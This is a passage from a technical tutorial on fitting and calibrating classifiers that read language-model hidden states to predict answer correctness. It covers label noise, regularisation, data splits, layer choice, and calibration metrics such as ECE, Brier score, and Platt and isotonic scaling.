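The classifier should be fitted on questions that were not in the base model's training data. A model usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new inputs, so a classifier fitted on that data would have too few examples of wrong answers and would overestimate how often the model is right on new questions. Few developers of language models publish their full training data, so it is hard to check whether a question was in it. For programming tasks, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, split the data by each model's release date.

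The answers should also come from the same procedure that will be used in deployment. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one classifier to predict whether a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was correct, and another to predict whether the majority vote of five sampled answers was correct. With a single answer, the model got 72% of mathematics problems right and the classifier had an AUROC of 0.84. With the majority vote, accuracy rose to 76% but the AUROC fell to 0.76.

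The next step is to mark each answer right or wrong. This is easy for code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) counts a program as right if it passes the task's unit tests. Factual answers are harder because the same answer can take many forms, so exact string matching would mark "United States of America" wrong if the reference answer is "USA". Xi and colleagues therefore used a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, as the grader. In a sample of 200 answers, string matching flagged 19 of its grades as doubtful, but human review found only one of them wrong, where the grader had treated two South African football stadiums as the same place.

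Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, gave a judge model three differently worded prompts and kept an answer only if all three verdicts matched. A human check of 100 items confirmed 98% of the labels. The filter also removes disputed answers from the test data, so the published scores are for answers that are relatively easy to grade.

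Grading errors change what the classifier learns. Suppose the grader marks a share $a$ of right answers wrong and a share $b$ of wrong answers right. An answer with correctness probability $p$ then gets the label "right" with probability

$$p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b \;=\; b+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

If a strict grader rejects 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, the formula gives $0.9p$. Even an ideal classifier trained on these labels would never output more than 0.9, so a threshold of 0.95 would withhold every answer. The ranking of the answers stays the same as long as $a$ and $b$ are the same for all of them and add up to less than 1. But a grader may err mostly on particular answers, such as obscure names with several spellings. The classifier can then learn to predict the grader's mistakes, and a test with labels from the same grader won't reveal this. Xi and colleagues mention this risk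 and don't rule it out for their own data.

The classifier's builders also need a rule for handling refusals. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, leave out questions that the model refuses to answer, while Xi and colleagues count an explicit "I don't know" as an error. Counting refusals as errors can make a classifier look better than it is, because such replies are easy to recognise without an abstention rule.

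### Fitting the weights

For each graded answer, the developer runs the base model over the text and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Logistic regression then looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[y_i\log \hat p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\Big]+\lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \hat p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b).$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state for answer $i$, $y_i$ is its label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $\sigma$ is the function from the first section that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracketed term rewards probabilities close to the outcome. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong.

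The last term penalizes large weights, and it matters because hidden states are long. The code study had 444 tasks and 2,560 numbers per task. With more adjustable values than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Without a penalty, its weights would keep growing and its scores on the training examples would approach 0 and 1, regardless of the real uncertainty. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights small and the scores more moderate.

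Another remedy is to shorten the hidden state first. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce 2,048 numbers to 16. The logistic regression then has only 17 values to fit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies PCA to the hidden states but leaves the surface features unchanged, so that PCA can't discard them.

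The classifier takes very little compute to run. Qwen3-14B has a hidden size of 5,120, so a linear classifier has 5,121 adjustable values, which fit in about 20 kilobytes. Scoring an answer takes 5,120 multiplications and about as many additions. The base model needs nearly three million times as many operations for every token it processes, or about 28 billion by the usual estimate of two per weight. Training requires more storage, because saving one token's hidden state at all 40 layers for 10,000 answers takes about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Most of the compute goes into generating the answers and having another large model grade them.

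The developer must also be able to read the model's hidden states, which isn't possible with services that return only text.

### Keeping the test questions separate

The developer needs three sets of questions, one for fitting the weights, one for choosing the settings (the validation data) and one for the final test. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues tried all 40 layers, two kinds of activation within each layer and eleven penalty strengths. With hundreds of combinations, some will do well on any set of questions by luck, so the winner's score on the validation data is too optimistic. They chose the settings using only TriviaQA validation questions. The best combination for Qwen3-14B was the hidden state at layer 24 with a strong penalty. For Ministral-3-8B, which has 34 layers, it was layer 20 with a penalty 200 times weaker, so settings from one model may be a poor guide to another.

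Validation data can't determine every choice. For Qwen3-14B, 40 combinations had Brier scores within 0.005 of the best on TriviaQA. On EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions, the worst of these 40 had an ECE of 0.079, compared with 0.014 for the chosen combination.

The preparation steps also must not use the test questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. It recomputes the scaling and the PCA each time, using only the other four fifths.

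A less obvious leak occurs when the base model answers each question several times. Suppose it gets one question right in nine of ten attempts, and seven of the attempts go into the training set and three into the test set. The classifier can learn that hidden states from this question usually mean "right", and then predict the other three well without having learned anything that applies to new questions. If the classifier reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the test inputs are exact copies of the training inputs, because the prompt is the same all ten times.

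All the answers to a question therefore belong in the same split. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) does this by grouping items with identical prompts. Liu and colleagues paired each question with an original and a rewritten source passage, and split the data by question so that the two versions stayed together. Margins of error should also account for this grouping, since ten answers to one question carry less information than one answer to each of ten questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples whole questions 10,000 times to compute its intervals.

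In the code study, the classifier had a mean test AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits. A classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.657, so some of the first classifier's performance might have come from information about prompt length in the hidden state. The study checks this by removing the part of each hidden-state value that prompt length linearly predicts.

### Choosing the token and the layer

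A classifier that reads the hidden state before the base model answers can save the computation needed to generate a bad answer. However, if the model would answer "Glasgow" on one attempt and "York" on another, the classifier gives both the same score, because its input depends only on the question.

Orgad and colleagues compared linear classifiers trained at different tokens in free-form responses, where the answer may be in the middle of a sentence. For example, in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the answer is "Hartford", but the last token comes several words later. They used another language model to find the exact answer. The table shows the classifiers' AUROC for two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

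| Token | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| End of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| End of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Reading at the exact answer worked best in all four cases, although for Llama on trivia it was only slightly better than reading at the end of the response. Liu and colleagues removed the tokens of the question, the retrieved passages or the answer from the classifier's input and retrained it each time. Removing the answer tokens lowered AUROC by about 0.01 when the model answered from memory and by about 0.02 when it had retrieved passages. Removing the question or the passages lowered it by at most 0.006. These small drops suggest that much of the information is available in more than one place.

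Small formatting details can change which token the hidden state is read from. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* strips the final full stop and the end-of-turn marker so that the hidden state comes from the last token of the number, name or option letter.

When a model reasons at length before answering, its features can be read before or after the reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues applied a linear classifier to GPT-OSS-20B's internal features before the model began to reason about mathematics problems. When they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. With more reasoning, more of what determines whether the answer is correct happens after the features are read. Xi and colleagues compared seven positions from the end of the reasoning onwards and chose the last token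 before the final answer, which was always close to the best. Although this position precedes the final answer, the model has usually already named that answer in its reasoning.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared correctness estimates from hidden states before and after the answer in five open-weight models. The estimates made after the answer had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) at most layers. To get some of this benefit before the model answers, Kale trained a classifier to estimate correctness from the later hidden state, then trained a linear regression to predict the classifier's output from the earlier one. The regression learns from graded targets, such as 0.8, instead of right-or-wrong labels. It recovered much of the improvement in calibration, but the base model still has to answer all the training questions in full.

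The best layer to read from is usually in the middle of the network or somewhat beyond it. Xi and colleagues found a broad plateau at about 60–65% of the depth, layers 21 to 27 for Qwen3-14B. Kale found the lowest ECE around layers 16 to 24 and often worse results in the final layers. Orgad and colleagues also favour middle to later layers. Where the features are read within a layer hardly matters. Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on four datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.848 with the full hidden state and 0.849 with the output of one component of the layer.

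### Combining layers

A developer can use all of the model's layers instead of choosing one. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) gave an early full account of this method in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, first released in 2018. Their base model was a network that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They trained it on 30,000 images and kept 10,000 for the correctness classifier, 10,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for the test. Holding images back lowered the network's accuracy to 90.4%, compared with a reported 92.5% for the usual training set.

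Their method has two stages. At each of 17 points in the network, a linear classifier estimates the class of the image from the activations $x_i$ at that point:

$$\hat y_i=\mathrm{softmax}(W_i x_i+b_i).$$

Each $\hat y_i$ contains ten numbers, one per class, and Chen and colleagues sorted them so that the first always belongs to the class the network predicted. A second model takes all 170 numbers and estimates whether that prediction is correct. If "deer" scores highest in the middle layers but "horse" scores highest in the last one, the second model can use the disagreement as evidence that the prediction is wrong.

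They tried this with clean training labels and again with 30% of those labels replaced by random wrong ones, which reduced the network's accuracy to 77.4%. The test labels stayed clean. The second model was either a logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives the AUROC.

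| Confidence score | Clean labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Boosted trees on the outputs only | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on all layers | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Boosted trees on all layers | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, the internal features added nothing, and the logistic regression did worse than softmax confidence, which needs no training. With noisy labels, training a classifier on the outputs alone raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80, and adding features from the inner layers raised it by another 0.08. The trees relied mainly on the last layer's scores for the two leading classes when the labels were clean, but with noisy labels they shifted to the second-to-last layer and used layers as far back as the twelfth. Chen and colleagues suspect that the last layer is affected most because it is directly exposed to the wrong labels. The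 gain is therefore evidence only that internal features help when the base model's output layer has learned from bad data.

The experiment also shows the effect of grading errors. With 30% of labels replaced, a right prediction counts as wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong one counts as right about 3% of the time because the random label sometimes matches it. By the formula above, even a perfect classifier's scores would reach only about 0.70. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold of only 0.59 was enough for 95% of accepted predictions to be right.

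A language model answering open questions has no fixed list of classes, so the first stage has no direct counterpart, and the classifier usually takes the hidden states themselves as input. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, are best known for asking models whether their own answers were true. According to Orgad and colleagues, they found the replies relatively well calibrated and also trained classifiers on an answer's final token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which became a standard point of comparison, showed that a simple classifier on hidden activations can predict whether a model's answer is truthful.

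Liu and colleagues reran Azaria and Mitchell's method on Qwen3.5-9B and obtained an AUROC of 0.795 on questions the model answered from memory. Their own classifier used the hidden states of every token at layer 17 and reached 0.834. Adding token probabilities, attention patterns and the size of each layer's updates raised this only to 0.839. Most of the improvement came from using the hidden states better, probably because the classifier used whole spans of text, though its design also differed in other ways. The extra signals helped somewhat more on three datasets not used in training, where they raised AUROC by 0.007 to 0.019.

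### Linear or more flexible classifiers

A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it cannot learn that a high value of one activation suggests a correct answer when another is low and a wrong answer when the other is high. A small neural network can learn this, but it has many more parameters to fit. The network in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. If the base model's hidden size is 4,096, the network has 1,090,049 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear classifier. Running it still takes little compute compared with the base model, so the main concern is whether there are enough graded answers to fit it.

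The table shows how much this varied in Lugoloobi and colleagues' results. It gives the AUROC of classifiers that read the internal features of several base models before the models answered.

| Base model and task | Success rate | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths, single answer | 72% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths, majority of five | 58% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
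| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code, any of five | 14% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code, any of five | 15% | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The neural network's 0.56 for the smaller coding model looks like a failed fit, since the network did almost as well as the linear classifier on the larger coding model. The network did better than the linear classifier for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as a sign that the information is still in the hidden states but has become less linear. They may be right, but the linear classifier was ahead at medium effort, and two settings of one model are too few to establish a trend.

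Kale also tested nonlinear classifiers but kept the linear ones because they performed best most consistently. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, boosted trees outperformed logistic regression by 0.03 on clean data and 0.01 on noisy data, and a two-layer neural network did about as well as the trees. However, these classifiers took 170 class scores as input, and trees may be less suited to thousands of raw activations. Logistic regression is a sensible default, and the validation data can show whether a more flexible classifier is worth using.

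### Features of the path through the layers

A hidden state shows where the computation stands at one layer. Eusebi and colleagues also wanted to use the route by which it got there. Each layer of a language model contains a small neural network, the MLP, which adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the hidden state. They recorded these updates at the last token of the prompt and added them up layer by layer:

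$$s_\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell} m_k.$$

The sums trace a path that ends at $s_L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Eusebi and colleagues describe this path with eleven numbers per layer, none of which depends on the overall size of the vectors. Three of them are

$$\cos(m_{\ell-1},m_\ell),\qquad \cos(s_\ell,s_L),\qquad \frac{\lVert s_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{k\le \ell}\lVert m_k\rVert}.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first formula compares the directions of successive updates, and the middle one measures how closely the path so far points towards its endpoint. The fraction divides the straight-line distance covered by the length of the path. For two updates of length 1, the fraction is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they cancel out.

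A logistic regression estimates the probability of an error from these features. It uses each feature twice, once as it is and once multiplied by softmax confidence, so that an abrupt turn can count for more when the model is confident. For a model with 80 layers, this makes about 1,600 inputs. The regression's penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer features to inspect.

Eusebi and colleagues tested the method on nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They used five datasets, each with 10,000 four-option questions, covering general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), common sense (HellaSwag), dialogue replies (HaluDial) and summaries (HaluSum). For each pair of model and dataset, they used 65% of the questions to fit the classifier and 15% to choose among 64 penalty settings. They then refitted the classifier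 on both parts and tested it on the remaining 20%.

The AURC (multiplied by 100) was lower than that of softmax confidence in 41 of the 45 cases and at most 0.2 points higher in the other four. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, where it fell from 50.5 to 28.7. Softmax confidence had done very badly there. Ranking answers at random gives an AURC equal to the error rate, so a model that gets half its answers wrong would score about 50. The gains were generally largest where softmax confidence was worst.

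They also trained a neural network on the raw hidden states of all layers and a version of the classifier without softmax confidence. The table shows the AURC (×100, lower is better), averaged over the nine models.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Path features only | Path features and softmax | Raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 21.1 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| CosmosQA | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
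| HellaSwag | 13.0 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| HaluDial | 23.3 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| HaluSum | 34.2 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 10.8 |

The path features alone did better than softmax confidence in 35 of the 45 cases, so they carry information of their own. On CosmosQA, where softmax confidence was already good, they were slightly worse on average, and combining the two was better than using either alone. The raw hidden states had the lowest AURC in most cases and did better than the combined classifier in 35 of 45, with a wide margin on HaluSum. Eusebi and colleagues report that their method "matches or outperforms" the raw hidden states in 24 cases, but that count is correct only if gaps of up to one point count as a match. Their features are therefore somewhat less accurate, but they give the classifier weights that a person can interpret.

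Qwen2.5-14B gave a right and a wrong answer on MMLU with the same softmax confidence of about 0.97. Only the wrong answer's path pointed towards its endpoint from the earliest layers, which may mean the model settled on it too soon. On HaluSum, the same model's errors tended to go with unusually large updates in the last quarter of the layers, while on CosmosQA the signs of error were weaker and more spread out. Individual weights should be interpreted with some caution, because one of the eleven features is 1 minus another, the cosine of successive updates. The fit can therefore exchange a weight on one for the opposite weight on the other without changing any prediction.

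The paper reports only AURC and AUROC, which measure ranking rather than calibration, although its title includes "calibrated uncertainty". Training also pulls the scores away from the true probabilities, because it gives right and wrong answers the same total weight however rare the errors are. If the base model is wrong 10% of the time, an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong gets an error score of about 0.5.

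## When can the classifier's output be read as a probability?

A correctness classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, but the number is a probability only if answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The scores from Eusebi and colleagues' classifier, for example, don't meet this condition. Such failures usually come from the loss function used in training, the mix of right and wrong training answers, or having too few training answers for thousands of features. A developer can correct some of these failures afterwards using a second set of graded answers.

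### Why log loss rewards true probabilities

Logistic regression minimises log loss, which is $-\log q$ for a right answer with score $q$ and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Take a large group of answers that look the same to the classifier, a share $p$ of which are right. If they all get the score $q$, the average loss and its slope are

$$L(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),\qquad L'(q)=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

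The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above $p$, so the loss is lowest at $q=p$. With $p=0.7$, the average loss is 0.611 for a score of 0.7, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9.

Some other reasonable-looking losses lack this property. The average absolute difference between score and outcome is 0.42 if all the answers in this group get 0.7, but only 0.30 if they all get 1, so training on that loss would push their scores toward 1. The average squared difference, known as the Brier score, is lowest at the true probability, just like log loss. Statisticians call such losses proper.

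The argument assumes that the classifier can give every such group its own score and that there is enough data to determine $p$. Often, neither assumption holds for logistic regression on hidden states.

### What the fitted regression guarantees

Write $z_i=w\cdot h_i+b$ for the total that the classifier turns into the score $\hat p_i$. This total is the log-odds of the score, $\log\frac{\hat p_i}{1-\hat p_i}$. The derivative of one answer's log loss with respect to $z_i$ is simply $\hat p_i-y_i$. Changing the constant $b$ changes every $z_i$ by the same amount, so the loss is at its minimum only if

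$$\sum_i(\hat p_i-y_i)=0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \sum_i\hat p_i=\sum_i y_i.$$

The scores on the training answers therefore add up to the number of those answers that are right. This holds even with a penalty on the weights, as long as the penalty does not apply to $b$. Xi and colleagues fitted their classifier for Qwen3-14B on 9,987 answers, of which 73.5% were right, so its average score on those answers must be 0.735.

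Without a penalty, a similar condition holds for each activation $j$:

$$\sum_i(\hat p_i-y_i)\,h_{ij}=0.$$

If one of the features were 1 for questions that ask for a date and 0 for all others, the classifier's average score on date questions would also equal the model's accuracy on them. This second condition no longer holds when the classifier is trained with a penalty on the weights.

Neither condition ensures that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, even in the training data. Suppose a classifier has a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and that 20%, 20% and 80% of the corresponding answers are right. The log-odds in a logistic regression must change by the same amount with each step in the feature, so the best fit gives scores of 0.12, 0.37 and 0.72. The average score is 0.4, the same as the overall accuracy, but none of the three scores matches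 the accuracy of the answers that receive it.

Even the classifier's average score can differ from the model's accuracy on a new set of questions. Qwen3-14B answers only 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and fitting the classifier to trivia questions doesn't guarantee that its average score on SimpleQA will be near 0.07.

### Too many features for too few answers

Without a penalty, a classifier with more features than graded answers gives its training examples scores close to 0 or 1, regardless of the real uncertainty. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that some overconfidence remains even when examples far outnumber features and the true probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly.

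Scores can be too extreme because chance patterns in the training sample push the classifier's weights away from their ideal values, which spreads the scores out. Suppose the true log-odds that an answer is correct vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and errors in the weights add independent noise of the same size. An answer with estimated log-odds of 2 gets a score of 0.88. But on average half of that 2 is noise, so answers with this score are right only about 71% of the time.

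More data reduces the calibration error, but slowly. According to *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022), earlier work found that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples per feature, so halving it takes twice as many graded answers. The 2021 paper gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ examples. Xi and colleagues had 5,120 features and 9,987 answers for Qwen3-14B, which gives a bound of 0.72. That is too loose to tell us much, and the good calibration they measured is due in large part to their strong penalty.

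The penalty moves the log-odds closer together, and because $b$ is not penalized, the scores move toward the overall accuracy. An extremely strong penalty would give every answer a score of 0.735, while a very weak one brings back the overconfidence. Log loss on held-out answers helps to find a strength in between, because it is much higher for confident errors. A wrong answer has a log loss of 4.6 at a score of 0.99 but only 1.6 at 0.8. AUROC is a poor guide to this choice because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

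In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) have base models pause while solving a maths problem to write a question about what is missing. A classifier reads the last layer's hidden state before and after that question, which makes 10,240 numbers for Qwen3-14B. Its training data came from only 100 problems in the grade-school set GSM8K and 15 in the competition set MATH-500, although each problem can supply several partial solutions. The Brier score improved from 0.157 for a base model with 1.7 billion weights to 0.121 for one with 14 billion, and Luo and colleagues describe the classifier as reasonably calibrated. That may be true, but the Brier score alone can't establish it, because it also depends on how often the answers are right. If 90% of answers were right, a constant score of 0.9 would achieve a Brier score of 0.09.

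### Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Many developers balance correct and incorrect answers during training so that both classes count equally. Otherwise, a classifier for a base model that is right 90% of the time may score nearly every answer above 0.5. Balancing has little effect on how the classifier ranks answers, but the scores no longer reflect how often the base model is right.

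Let $\pi$ be the share of right answers in the data. Balanced training gives each right answer a weight proportional to $1/\pi$ and each wrong one a weight proportional to $1/(1-\pi)$. For a group of answers with correctness probability $p$, the loss becomes

$$-\frac{p}{\pi}\log q-\frac{1-p}{1-\pi}\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

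$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The developer only has to add the constant $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ to $b$. If 90% of answers are right, the constant is 2.20. The table shows what the balanced scores mean for two base models with different accuracies.

| Balanced score | True probability if 90% are right | True probability if 20% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
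| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

A balanced score of 0.5 means only that the answer is as likely to be right as the average answer. For the more accurate base model, reading a score of 0.8 as a probability implies a 20% chance of error, which is seven times too high. For the weaker model, an answer with that score has a 50% chance of being right.

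Discarding right answers until the two classes are the same size has the same effect on the scores and wastes data. If 1,000 of 10,000 answers were wrong, it would discard 8,000 graded answers.

The correction is exact only if the classifier has learned the balanced probabilities accurately. Otherwise, the corrected scores may still have the wrong average. Keeping the weights fixed and refitting $b$ on answers in their natural proportions corrects the average, because the scores then add up to the number of right answers. The simplest option for a developer who wants probabilities is not to balance the classes.

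### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration fits a function that converts the classifier's scores into better probabilities. It needs graded answers that were not used to fit the classifier, because an overfitted classifier performs much better on its training data than on new questions. Again, all the answers to one question should go in the same split. Three methods are common, and each can take either the original score or its log-odds $z$ as input.

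Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number $T$:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that minimises log loss on the held-out answers. All scores move towards 0.5 if $T$ is above 1 and away from it if $T$ is below 1. For softmax confidence, the same method divides the raw value of every possible answer by $T$ before applying softmax. Fitting one parameter takes little data, but it can correct only one kind of error. Temperature scaling cannot undo the effect of balanced training, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and so stays at 0.5 whatever $T$ is.

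Platt scaling adds a second parameter and amounts to a logistic regression with the log-odds as its only feature:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+c)}}.$$

The slope $a$ corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious, and the constant $c$ corrects their average. Because the fit doesn't penalize $c$, the new scores add up to the number of right answers in the held-out data. A few hundred answers can be enough to fit these two parameters. Platt scaling fails if the errors in the scores don't follow its smooth curve, for example if scores of 0.6 and 0.95 are accurate but scores of 0.8 are far too high.

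Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the held-out answers by score and uses each answer's outcome, 0 or 1, as its initial estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one for the next higher score, it merges the two into a group and replaces both with the group's average outcome. It repeats this until the estimates no longer fall as the score rises.

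The table shows the results of applying all three methods to the ten answers from the first section. The best temperature is 0.90, and Platt scaling gives $a=1.15$ and $c=-0.17$.

| Score | Outcome | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.85 | right | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
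| 0.60 | right | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | right | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.20 | wrong | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 |

Isotonic regression merges 0.40 with 0.50, because the answer scored 0.40 is right and the one scored 0.50 is wrong, and then merges the three scores from 0.60 to 0.80. Each value it returns is the accuracy of its group, so the scores look perfectly calibrated on these ten answers. But the claim that every answer above 0.85 is certainly right rests on three examples. The method fits a step function and needs enough answers for each step. Estimating an accuracy of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.02 takes 225 answers, so ten steps may need a couple of thousand.

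Temperature and Platt scaling (with a positive slope) keep the answers in the same order, and isotonic regression changes the order only by creating ties. Whether recalibration changes which answers a system withholds depends on how the system sets its threshold. Recalibration can't separate answers that share a score but have different chances of being right, which is why the 2022 theory paper calls calibration "only a very partial fix" for the estimates of a logistic regression.

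Xi and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA. The ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.178 to 0.047 with Platt scaling and to 0.013 with isotonic regression. When they applied the same curves to three other question sets, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.294 and 0.274 respectively, still several times the hidden-state classifier's 0.06. The curves reflected how often a stated "95" was right on TriviaQA, but on harder questions the model's stated confidence stayed high while its accuracy fell.

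### The limits of the expected calibration error

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. In a group of $n_b$ answers with correctness probability $p$, the share of correct answers differs from $p$ by about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$ on average. The ECE averages the absolute differences across groups, so positive and negative differences don't cancel. For scores spread evenly over ten groups, the expected ECE is about $0.31/\sqrt{n_b}$, which is 0.044 for 500 independent answers in total and 0.010 for 10,000.

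Xi and colleagues saw this effect with their Qwen3-14B classifier. Its ECE was 0.015 over all 10,000 TriviaQA test answers, but ranged from 0.028 to 0.053 in ten random samples of 500 answers. Even the full-sample figure is close to the minimum expected from chance alone, particularly since the 10,000 answers come from only 1,000 questions. Choosing between a classifier with an ECE of 0.02 on a large test set and one with 0.04 on a small test set therefore requires accounting for the difference in sample size.

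Grouping can also hide errors. Suppose half the answers in the group from 0.8 to 0.9 have a score of 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.89 and are right 81% of the time. The group's average score and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE, even though the scores are wrong and rank the answers in the wrong order. Narrower groups would reveal the problem, but they contain fewer answers, which increases the error due to chance.

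The Brier score has neither problem, because it uses no groups and its expected value is the same for 500 answers as for 10,000. It also penalizes the constant score that gets a perfect ECE, which is useless for abstention because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. That constant is the baseline for judging a classifier's Brier score. If the base model has accuracy $a$, always giving the score $a$ yields a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5 but only 0.065 at an accuracy of 0.07. A classifier with a higher Brier score than this gives worse probability estimates than the constant does.

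### Measurements on language models

*Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (2024) introduced ActCab, a classifier on a language model's activations. On five question-answering benchmarks, ActCab reduced the ECE by 39% relative to methods based on output probabilities or on agreement among repeated answers. This relative reduction doesn't show how well calibrated ActCab is, since a 39% reduction from an ECE of 0.30 would still leave 0.18. The experiments did not cover paragraph-length answers, which can contain both correct and incorrect claims.

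Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, measured how easily a disturbance dislodges the answer. Their method, CCPS, takes the last layer's hidden state $H$ behind each answer token and finds the direction $d$ in which the probability of that token falls fastest. It then moves the hidden state along this direction in five steps,

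$$H_s=H+\epsilon_s d,\qquad \epsilon_s=4,\,8,\,12,\,16,\,20,$$

and recomputes the model's output probabilities after each one. The features include how far the hidden state has to move before another token becomes the most probable, and how large the lead of the top token is after each step. A small neural network converts these features into a correctness probability. Larger leads and longer distances count in favour of the answer.

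Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The ECE was between 0.058 and 0.065 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, between 0.042 and 0.046 on the harder MMLU-Pro, and between 0.067 and 0.087 when the models answered MMLU questions in their own words. These figures are averages over separate tasks. Many MMLU subjects have a few hundred questions or fewer, so part of the remaining error may be due to chance.

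A comparison of CCPS with LitCab, which trains one linear layer to adjust the model's output values, shows why the ECE should be read alongside the Brier score. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice MMLU, both methods had an AUROC of 0.771, and CCPS had the lower ECE (0.065 against 0.109). Their Brier scores were much closer, at 0.171 and 0.181. On open-ended questions with Qwen2.5-14B, CCPS again had a lower ECE than a method that fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers (0.067 against 0.094), but its AUROC was worse (0.666 against 0.693). These differences nearly cancelled out in the Brier scores, which were 0.225 and 0.226.

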